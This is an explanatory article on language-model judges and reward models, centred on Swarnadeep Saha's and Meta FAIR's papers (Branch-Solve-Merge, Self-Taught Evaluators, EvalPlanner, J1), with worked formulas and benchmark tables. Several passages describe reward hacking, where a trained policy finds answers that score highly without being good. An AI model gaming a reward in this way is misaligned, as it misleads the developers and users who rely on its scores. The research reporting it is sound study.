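# Swarnadeep Saha's research on language-model judges and Meta FAIR's work on self-improving evaluators

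## Reward models, language-model judges and the researchers at Meta

Swarnadeep Saha is a researcher at FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research, who works on language models that judge the answers of other language models. A judge receives an instruction with one or two answers, and either rates an answer or picks the better one. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks and to supply rewards for training new models, so a fault in a judge can pass into every model trained with it. Saha was the first author of Branch-Solve-Merge (2023) and EvalPlanner (January 2025), and the last author of J1 (2025), by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues. These papers belong to a longer line of research at FAIR. Much of its method comes from two 2024 papers that Saha did not write, Self-Rewarding Language Models and Self-Taught Evaluators, in which a model produces training data for its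 own judging with few or no human labels.

### From human comparisons to a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This objective gives every token the same weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field. The resulting model can continue a text in the manner of its training data, but it has not been trained to prefer good answers to poor ones. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to reproduce good answers to a curated set of instructions. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of merely continuing it, but still only gives it examples to copy. To learn from its own attempts, the model needs a measure of how good they are.

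For mathematics and code, a program can often measure an answer's quality by comparing the final result with a known one or by running tests. People can judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful, which no program can check, but their time is expensive, and it is much easier to collect rankings from them than scores for single answers. Researchers have therefore usually collected comparisons and used them to fit a scalar reward model, which gives an answer a single number with no written reasoning.

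In OpenAI's version of the procedure, which the survey by Wang and colleagues describes, people ranked several answers to the same prompt, typically between four and nine. The developers then broke each ranking into pairs, six from a ranking of four answers and 36 from a ranking of nine. Each is a preference pair, with one chosen and one rejected answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

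P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and σ turns any number into a probability. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, then σ(2 − 1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would prefer a 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, and a single score means little on its own. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people made more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. In this example, it is about 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b.

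The recorded choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, so a near-tie and an obvious win count the same in training. A more serious problem arises when developers train another model, called the policy, to maximize the reward model's scores. The policy may find answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic measured this effect in 2022 by splitting its preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. It then trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high rewards, where the first model's scores were too high. Larger reward models were considerably more robust.

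### Judges that write before they decide

A judge that is a generative language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, its final statement of which answer is better. For example, it can list what a good answer would need, or solve the problem and compare its solution with the answers. Researchers call such a judge a generative reward model when its output serves as a reward. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue that because scalar reward models write no chain of thought, they are prone to reward hacking and of limited use on complex reasoning.

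Written reasoning does not always give a judge an advantage, however. Whitehouse and colleagues list two 27-billion-parameter judges from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one scalar and one generative, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. On a test of whether a judge can recognise correct answers, the scalar model picked the right one in 66.7% of pairs and the generative model in 59.8%. Much depends on how a judge learns to reason, which is the problem the FAIR papers address.

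Reasoning judges also need a lot of computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their policies on four machines with eight graphics processors each, and needed four more such machines to run the reasoning judges. Developers outside Meta have used such judges despite this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for instance, describes a judge that writes a verdict and rewards a policy for open-ended helpfulness, which can't be checked automatically.

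A pairwise judge compares two answers to an instruction, while a pointwise judge scores one answer, say from 0 to 10. The pairwise judge's task is easier in one respect, because it can compare the answers directly. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight answers need eight pointwise scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues therefore relied mainly on pointwise judges, although these can give the same score to two answers of different quality.

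Testing a judge on each pair in both orders matters because of position bias, the tendency to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. Suppose a judge evaluates ten pairs, once in each order, and is right on seven each time. Its accuracy is 70% in both rounds, but it may be right both times on only five pairs, right once on four and wrong both times on one. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, is then 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer would have about 50% accuracy on randomly ordered pairs but zero position-consistent accuracy. For a judge that tosses a coin each time, the expected scores would be 50% and 25%.

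The gap also appears in real judges. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pairwise judge with 70 billion parameters that was right on 72.9% of pairs in one order and 72.3% in the other, but on only 61.2% in both orders. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 21.9% of the pairs, which can't be inferred from the two single-order accuracies.

Length bias is a tendency to favour the longer answer whatever its quality. Swapping the order of the answers does not expose it, because order does not affect length. A judge that always picks the longer answer never changes its verdict after a swap. If the better answer is longer in six of ten pairs, this judge's position-consistent accuracy is 60%, ten points above that of the judge in the earlier example, even though it ignores the content of the answers.

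Four benchmarks recur in the research on judges, all of them collections of answer pairs for which the better answer is already known:

- RewardBench tests whether a judge picks the better answer in about 3,000 pairs from ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) tests agreement with 10,200 human preferences from the voting site Chatbot Arena and, in a separate part, the ability to recognise correct answers in 12,700 pairs from mathematics, science, coding and other checkable tasks.
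- JudgeBench tests judges on difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, 350 of them in the version that the J1 paper uses.
- RM-Bench tests, on about 4,000 samples, whether a judge notices subtle differences of content and resists differences of style.

Scores on these benchmarks are not directly comparable. Whitehouse and colleagues report ordinary accuracy, with the answers in random order, for three of them. For JudgeBench they report position-consistent accuracy, which requires the judge to pick the better answer in both orders. Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 69.5 on RewardBench and 32.3 on JudgeBench, where random guessing would get 25.

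### Three ways to train a model, or a judge

The methods described so far for training a model to answer also apply to training a judge, whose output is some reasoning followed by a verdict or a score. *JURIST* (2026), a paper on small judges for computer code, notes that researchers have trained reasoning judges on preference data, on synthetic pairs, and by reinforcement learning with a reward that checks the verdict. Models produce synthetic preference pairs, and each pair's label follows from how they made it rather than from a person's opinion. The simplest way to use such data is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect judgments that reached the right verdict and train the judge to make each token in those judgments more probable.

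Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also makes use of the bad examples. For an input x it takes a chosen output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, and lowers this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to output y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The loss is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score, so DPO needs no separate reward model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 1.39β. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about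 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the largest effect on its weights.

In its basic form DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, which another model may have written. As training goes on, the model moves away from the outputs in that set. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning that it learns from outputs that the model itself samples during training. For each input the model writes a group of outputs, each output receives a reward, and GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

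advantage of output i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the same pair, and six reach the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right judgment has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the right judgments more probable and the wrong ones less so, within a limit on how far one update can go. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

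GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an output. When it is used to train a judge, the reasoning is therefore rewarded or penalized along with the verdict, and nobody has to label the reasoning separately. This is convenient because good reasoning about an answer is much harder to label than the verdict. However, a judge that reasons badly and reaches the right verdict by luck still earns the full reward.

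### Saha and his colleagues

Saha's work on grading predates language-model judges. His list of publications, *Research*, includes a 2018 paper with Smit Marvaniya and others on deriving a scoring rubric from students' answers to grade short answers automatically. His doctoral research at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, under Mohit Bansal, was mostly about models that show their reasoning. PRover (2020) generates a proof to make a model's reasoning over written rules interpretable. ExplaGraphs (2021) required models to present commonsense explanations as graphs. A 2023 paper examined whether explanations from one language model can improve a weaker one, and ReCEval, also from 2023, evaluated chains of reasoning for correctness and informativeness.

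Branch-Solve-Merge combined the two interests. While a doctoral student, Saha wrote it with Bansal and researchers at Meta, including Jason Weston and Xian Li. In this method, a model divides an evaluation into separate criteria before reaching an overall judgment. After his doctorate, Saha joined FAIR, where he led EvalPlanner, in which the judge begins by writing an evaluation plan. ML Anthology's *Saha, Swarnadeep* page lists EvalPlanner, under a longer title, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, and J1 at ICLR in 2026.

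Weston and Li co-wrote all five papers in the table. Tianlu Wang, who led Self-Taught Evaluators, is the clearest personal link between that paper and the two that Saha wrote at FAIR.

| Paper | First posted | First author | Saha's role | Weston, Li and Tianlu Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Solve-Merge | October 2023 | Swarnadeep Saha | First author | Weston, Li |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | January 2024 | Weizhe Yuan | Not an author | Weston, Li |
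| Self-Taught Evaluators | August 2024 | Tianlu Wang | Not an author | All three |
| EvalPlanner | January 2025 | Swarnadeep Saha | First author | All three |
| J1 | May 2025 | Chenxi Whitehouse | Last author | All three |

Saha was still at FAIR in March 2026, according to a paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that also lists Weston, Li, Whitehouse and Yuan there. In part of that work, the researchers train a judge on the policy's own answers and then use its judgments as the policy's reward.

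## Training a judge without human preference labels

To train a judge on a pair of answers, researchers need to know which answer is better. Human labels are expensive, and they go out of date as newer models write better answers. In 2024, FAIR researchers published two alternatives. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, a model scores its own answers, and the higher-scoring answer counts as better. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, the researchers have a model write one answer that should be worse, so they know the label before any judge reads the pair.

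Both methods are called self-improvement, but a self-rewarding model trains on its own mistaken judgments, whereas with a constructed label, researchers can compare the judge's verdict with the label and discard the judgment if it is wrong.

### Labels from the judge's own scores

Yuan and colleagues assume that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. A reward model trained on human preferences may judge no better than the people who supplied them. Developers also usually freeze it before training the policy, so it cannot improve as the policy does. Yuan and colleagues instead propose a single model that both answers instructions and scores the answers.

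The method still begins with human data. The researchers took it from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on 3,200 top-ranked answers and on 1,630 examples of judging. People did not write these judging examples. A version of the model trained only on the answers wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as people had. Each later round then has five steps:

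1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new instructions in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
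5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Under the scoring prompt, the model adds up points for each answer. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an assistant would write it, and a fifth for being expert with nothing superfluous. The model justifies the total in up to 100 words. If four answers have average scores of 2.67, 3.33, 3.33 and 4.33, the last becomes the chosen answer, the first becomes the rejected one, and the middle two go unused.

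The wording of this prompt had a large effect on how often the model agreed with human rankings. Before any training on judging examples, it agreed on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on 26.6% with a prompt that presented five levels of quality as a multiple choice.

| Round | Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% |
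| 1 | Human-written answers and judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| 2 | DPO on 3,964 self-scored pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | DPO on 6,942 self-scored pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions. The win rate doubled between the first round and the third, but the average answer also became 2.3 times as long, so length bias may explain part of the gain. When the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 instructions blind, they also preferred those from the later rounds. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

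The figures for judging are less impressive. Agreement with people rose by 13.6 points when the researchers added the judging examples, which they had filtered with human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds added only 3.0 points. This measure also cannot test the premise about superhuman feedback, because a judge better than the human raters would disagree with them wherever they were wrong.

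The small gain in judging is unsurprising, since the self-scored pairs contain answers, not judgments. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at FAIR, Berkeley and New York University tried to fix this by adding a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on the judging examples from the earlier paper. For each instruction, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The researchers take the answer whose scores vary most, and the model, acting as meta-judge, compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers convert the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and use the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments as a preference pair for DPO. The same training run also includes pairs of answers, chosen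 with a rule that favours the shorter of two answers with similar scores.

After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, compared with 27.3% without the meta-judge.

There is less evidence that the judge itself improved. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the original Llama model did so 56.0% of the time, a difference of two or three pairs. Training without the meta-judge lowered the figure to 53.0%. The meta-judge also became biased towards judgments with higher scores, favouring them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from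 better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. A meta-judge can't remove the underlying difficulty, because its preferences also come from the model and nothing outside the model checks them.

### Later analysis of self-rewarding

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the original definition of self-rewarding, in which a model scores its own answers by written judgment. They found that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike as training continues, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best. With Llama 3.1-8B, the gap between their scores, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over the rounds. When the two answers are nearly the same, DPO's changes to their probabilities almost cancel, and the researchers prove that the training signal fades as the model's internal representations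 of the answers converge. They therefore took rejected answers from the initial model where those scored lower, and chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained model where those scored higher. With the same amount of computation, this gave a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding.

The labels may also be unreliable. A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit judge, because the change in an answer's probability during training acts as a score. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the original loop on Mistral-7B and compared this implicit score with the model's written judgments. The two disagreed on between 48% and 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance, even on pairs the model had just trained on. For those pairs, the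 implicit score mostly reproduces the previous round's labels, so the model's new judgments differed from its old ones about half the time. The new judgments may have corrected earlier mistakes, but a steadily improving judge would be unlikely to change so many of them. The original experiment used a model ten times larger, which might be more consistent.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical guarantee, but for a different kind of reward. They define the reward for answer y to prompt x as log π(y|x), the logarithm of that answer's probability. No written judgment or five-point scale enters the analysis. Let y* be the model's own most likely answer. After T rounds with n pairs each, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove:

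P[ π(y*|x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The left side is the probability, over prompts, that the model still gives its most probable answer too low a probability, where δ sets the threshold. On the right, c is the lowest probability the model gives that answer in any round, and γ measures the smallest gap between the most probable answer and the second most probable. The starting model enters through κ₀, the average of 1/π(y*|x) before training. κ₀ is 2 if the starting model gives its most probable answer a probability of 1/2 on every prompt, and 100 if it gives 1/100. Only the last term contains κ₀, and it shrinks with every round, so a poor starting model matters less as training continues. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by √11, or about 3.3.

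The theorem, however, guarantees confidence, not correctness. If a model's most likely answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney, it satisfies the theorem by becoming nearly certain of Sydney. The proof also does not explain Yuan and colleagues' results, because they used a different reward.

Experiments with related rewards show how this can go wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) covers rewards based on a model's confidence or on the majority vote among its answers, which again are not written judgments. Training on majority votes at first matched training on the correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Rewards based on a model's explicit verdicts on its own answers can fail too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on such verdicts until it accepted 94% of its answers, of which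 about 20% were correct.

Theoretical work suggests that the judge limits self-improvement. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one line of theory that treats self-improvement as "sharpening", in which the model becomes more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Another result in the survey is that the accuracy of the verifier, the part of the system that checks answers, limits how much the model can improve. Yuan and colleagues hoped to raise that limit by improving the judge as well, but their three-point gain is weak evidence that the loop can keep raising it for long.

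### Labels from how the pair was made

Tianlu Wang and colleagues take the preference label from how each answer was produced instead of asking the judge for it. They have a model answer an instruction and use this as the chosen answer. The model then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, along with a good answer to it. They use this second answer as the rejected one for the original instruction.

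Suppose a user asks, "My train leaves at 14:20 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The normal answer is two hours and 45 minutes. An altered instruction might be, "My train leaves at 14:20 and the journey takes two hours and 45 minutes. When does it arrive?" A good answer explains the addition and gives 17:05. That answer is fluent and its arithmetic is right, but it is useless as a reply to the first question.

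The judge receives the original question with both answers in random order and writes 15 judgments. From those that favour the chosen answer, the researchers pick one at random for the training set. If none do, they discard the pair. They then fine-tune the judge on the selected judgments, including the reasoning, and use the improved judge to write new judgments for the next round. Every round of fine-tuning starts from the original model.

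A simpler method is to ask a model directly for a bad answer. In a comparison using the same original instructions, judges trained this way scored 80.7 on RewardBench, while judges trained with altered instructions scored 83.8.

The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but Mistral's Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct wrote all the answers in the main experiment and the judgments for the first round. "Self-taught" therefore describes only the later rounds of judging. One round of training on Mixtral's data raised the judge's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 83.9. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments, the score rose to 81.4, so the method can work without a second model, though less well.

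The instructions were 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For comparison, the researchers trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with 10,000 human annotations. The table gives RewardBench scores for both versions, overall and for the reasoning category.

| Round | Constructed labels, overall | Human labels, overall | Constructed labels, reasoning | Human labels, reasoning |
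|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 88.3 | – | 81.0 | – |

Taking the majority verdict of 32 judgments raised the best score to 88.7. The paper mainly compares a score of 88.3, after five rounds of training on constructed labels, with 85.6, after one round on human labels. With equal rounds of training, human labels scored higher at first, and constructed labels scored slightly higher from the third round. That is still a strong result for a method that needs no human preferences, and EvalPlanner and J1 later used pairs constructed in a similar way.

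The gain was smaller on MT-Bench, where agreement with human preferences rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The final judge kept some position bias. It was right on 91.1% of RewardBench pairs when the better answer came second and on 85.5% when it came first.

### Where constructed labels can fail

The answer labeled worse is sometimes just as good. In a training example from Tianlu Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers apply the same formula and arrive at 35%, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge gives the first 24 points out of 25 and the second 23, on the grounds that "percentage difference" is more specific. If anything, "increase" describes the calculation better. Fine-tuning on such a judgment trains the model to find a reason for a verdict when the answers hardly differ.

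Filtering by the label removes few of these mislabelled pairs, because a pair is kept if even one of its 15 judgments matches the label. A judge that picks each answer half the time will almost certainly produce a match. Even a judge that correctly picks the "rejected" answer 90% of the time has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of producing at least one match. The mislabelled pair then enters the training set with a judgment in favor of the wrong answer.

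A judge might also learn to notice that an answer addresses a different question, without learning much about quality. The gains fit this concern. Accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs rose from 58.9 to 84.2, but many of those pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier test that also includes wrong answers made by answering a related instruction. The reasoning score rose only 2.5 points over five rounds, even though all the training instructions were reasoning questions. In a separate one-round experiment, the researchers used school mathematics problems and labelled answers by whether the final result was correct. This gave a higher reasoning score than altered instructions did (83.0 against 81.6) but a lower overall score (79.3 against 83.5).

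A better test uses answers that all address the same question. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judges pick the best of ten answers that one model had written to the same instruction. A score of 0 means the judge's picks were no better than the model's default answers, and 1 means it always picked the best answer available. The 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught Evaluator scored 0.095, while two other judges of that size, SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic, scored 0.171 and 0.177. Choosing at random would score −0.193, so the Self-Taught Evaluator could detect some differences in quality beyond relevance, whether it gained that ability in training or kept it from Llama. The other judges differ from it in more than their training pairs, so their lead can't be attributed to its use of altered instructions alone.

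Filtering also limits what a judge can learn from difficult pairs, because it learns nothing from a pair it never gets right. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, a related FAIR project on judges of answers about images. They made worse answers by inserting errors into descriptions, and kept a pair only if the judge gave the correct verdict with the answers in both orders. Only 19% of the data passed at first, and 43% by the fourth round. The judge also improved little on faults that were not in the pairs. The researchers had generated no harmful content, and accuracy on safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%.

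For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues compared labels based on the known correct answer with labels based on the model's most common answer in 16 attempts. The second kind partly relies on the model's own opinion and is sometimes wrong, but it produced better judges on two groups of test questions, by 8.6% and 9.5% on average. One reason was that more pairs passed the filter. With training sets of equal size, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. The researchers suspect that the judge often reaches a correct verdict through unsound reasoning, which the filter cannot detect. In one example, the judge chose the right answer because of its style and overlooked the transcription error in the other.

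## Planning an evaluation before giving a verdict

A judge that reads two answers and then explains its choice can give reasons that fit a choice it has already made. One safeguard is to have the judge write an evaluation plan before it reads the answers, setting out the steps or criteria it will use for that particular instruction. Saha led two papers on this idea. Branch-Solve-Merge uses only prompting, while EvalPlanner trains the judge on its own plans.

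Suppose a judge is comparing two responses to the instruction "Write a 50-word note apologising to a neighbour for last night's noise," and the warmer one is 90 words long. A fixed rubric, like the five-point scale in Self-Rewarding Language Models, applies the same questions about relevance and clarity to these notes as to a proof. A judge that reasons freely comments on whatever stands out, perhaps the warmth of one note. An evaluation plan could be to count the words, check that the writer apologises without making excuses, and then compare the tone. A judge that follows this plan is less likely to overlook that the warmer note is too long.

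In both papers, the model writes its plan from the instruction alone, before seeing the answers. In the EvalPlanner paper, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) withhold the answers so that the plan describes how to evaluate them but doesn't begin the evaluation. The model then can't choose criteria to favour one of the answers, and the order of the answers can't affect the plan. However, the plan may miss an unexpected fault, such as an invented quotation in an answer to a question that didn't call for quotations.

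### Branch-Solve-Merge

In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) split an evaluation into three modules. In their main example, Llama-2-70B-chat compares two answers to a writing task about a trip to Hawaii.

1. **Branch.** The model reads the task and writes up to five criteria, each with a short description. For the Hawaii task they include clarity and relevance, which covers whether an answer deals with the must-see attractions.
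2. **Solve.** The model judges both answers on one criterion at a time, in a separate call for each. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 and an explanation.
3. **Merge.** The program adds up each answer's scores, and the higher total wins. If answer A scored 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3, and answer B scored 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4, B would win by 21 to 18. B also wins in the paper's example.

The program then repeats the evaluation with the answers in the opposite order. If the two runs disagree, it records a tie. With five criteria, each run needs one call for the plan and five for the scores, so the whole evaluation takes 12 calls. Reusing the plan in the second run would reduce this to 11. A judge that gives its verdict in a single call would need two calls, one for each order.

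The researchers tested the method on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight subjects. Answers from six models form 15 pairs for each question and each follow-up, or 300 pairs per subject, and the dataset has 3,000 expert human judgments. The table gives results for the writing questions, with the model's figure without Branch-Solve-Merge before each arrow and its figure with the method after it. Position bias is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. Length bias is how often the judge fails to prefer the shorter answer when people preferred it.

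| Judge | Agreement with people | Position bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 39% → 41% | 62.3% → 48.3% | 54.9% → 53.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51% → 56% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 48.1% → 42.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 43% → 55% | 51.7% → 17.3% | 54.9% → 39.1% |
| GPT-4 | 59% → 62% | 17.3% → 17.0% | 39.1% → 36.8% |

The largest gain was on science and technology questions, where Llama-2-70B's agreement with people rose from 46% to 72%, matching GPT-4's. Its position bias on those questions fell from 59.3% to 10.3%.

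These measures are not independent. A change of verdict counts as a tie, so a judge with strong position bias records many ties. Most of those count as disagreements when a person preferred one answer, so some of the gain in agreement probably comes from greater consistency. Ties may also raise the measured length bias, because a judge that records a tie has not preferred the shorter answer.

The plan itself accounts for little of Branch-Solve-Merge's gain on the writing pairs. Llama-2-70B agreed with people on 43% of the pairs without a plan, and on the same share when it wrote criteria but applied them all in one call. The criteria raised agreement on follow-up questions from 34% to 43% but lowered it on first questions from 53% to 43%. Taking the majority verdict of several judgments made without a plan, as many as Branch-Solve-Merge had criteria, raised overall agreement to 52%. Branch-Solve-Merge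 reached 55%, so repeated judging alone produced nine of the 12 points it gained, and judging different criteria separately added three.

In a smaller test on 100 writing pairs, the researchers varied the maximum number of criteria from two to five. Agreement stayed between 50% and 53%, while position bias fell from 22% to 12%. Adding up more scores seems to make the verdict more consistent but not much more accurate.

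Good criteria are also of limited use to a judge that can't solve the problem. On reasoning questions, Branch-Solve-Merge raised Llama-2-70B's agreement from 47% to 57% when the prompt included an answer written by GPT-4. Without that answer, agreement rose only from 46% to 48% on a sample of 100 pairs.

The researchers also used the method to write stories that had to include ten given concepts, by writing two shorter stories and merging them. GPT-4 chose the merged stories over ordinary Llama-2-70B stories 93% of the time.

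### How EvalPlanner builds its training data

EvalPlanner removes the limit of five criteria and the separate calls. The judge writes a plan in whatever form suits the instruction, carries it out step by step and gives a verdict, all in one output. The plan may contain test cases for a program or a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

In one example, a user supplies a description of a French pub called The Phoenix and asks only for its name and "eatType". Answer A also gives the location and price range, while answer B gives only what the user requested. The judge plans to check the requested attributes, their values and any additional information. Its plan also includes a reference answer that lists the type as "French pub". Following this plan, the judge faults both answers for writing "pub" but prefers B because A includes extra details. The reference answer is arguably wrong, since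 "French" may describe the food. This doesn't affect the verdict because both answers wrote "pub", but it shows how an error in a plan can carry over into the evaluation.

Saha and colleagues describe the process as a sum over possible plans and executions:

P(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e P(z | x) · P(e | z, x, a, b) · P(y | e, z, x, a, b)

In this formula, x is the instruction, a and b are the answers, z is the plan, e is its execution and y is the verdict. The plan's probability depends only on x. Suppose a judge writes a good plan 60% of the time and reaches the right verdict in 90% of those cases. Otherwise it writes a poor plan and is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Writing the good plan 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 82%. If the judge instead carried out the poor plan well enough to be right 75% of the time, accuracy would rise to 84%.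 Training can therefore raise accuracy by improving either the choice of plan or its execution.

The researchers started with 17,588 pairs of answers to WildChat instructions. Self-Taught Evaluators had produced these pairs by altering the instruction. They added 4,141 pairs for problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. For these, they sampled solutions from Mixtral and used one with the right final answer as the chosen response and one with a wrong final answer as the rejected response.

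The seed model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then wrote five plans for each instruction. It carried out each plan eight times, four times for each order of the two answers. This gave 40 reasoning traces per instruction, each with a plan, an execution and a verdict. A trace counts as correct if its verdict matches the pair's label.

To make training pairs for DPO, the researchers matched every correct trace with every incorrect one that had the same plan and the same order of answers. If three of the four executions are right, this produces three pairs. Two right and two wrong produce four pairs, and if all four reach the same verdict, there are none. Five plans in two orders can therefore produce at most 40 pairs per instruction, and an instruction on which the judge is always right or always wrong contributes nothing to DPO training.

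Training had three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the seed model on 5,000 instructions, half from each source, with one randomly chosen correct trace for each.
2. They trained the result with DPO on pairs of traces for the same 5,000 instructions.
3. They used this new model to write traces for the remaining instructions, about 16,700, and trained it with DPO on those.

The seed model wrote its plans from the instruction alone, but the trained judge receives the instruction and both answers together, so the answers can influence its plan. They could already influence the plans used in the third stage, because the researchers took those plans from full traces written by the second-stage model.

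### What DPO can teach about plans

Because the two traces in a pair share a plan, DPO may not teach the judge directly which plans are better. The DPO loss depends on how much more probable each trace has become since before training. For a trace with plan z, execution e and verdict y, and leaving out the instruction and answers, this change splits into two parts:

log [π(z, e, y) / π₀(z, e, y)] = log [π(z) / π₀(z)] + log [π(e, y | z) / π₀(e, y | z)]

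DPO subtracts this quantity for the rejected trace from the same quantity for the chosen one. The plan is identical in both, so the first term on the right cancels and only the execution and the verdict affect the loss. If the plan became twice as probable, for instance, both logarithms would rise by 0.69 and their difference would stay the same. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived the same result for models that extract structured data from text. They showed that tokens that two outputs share before their first difference cancel in DPO's gradient.

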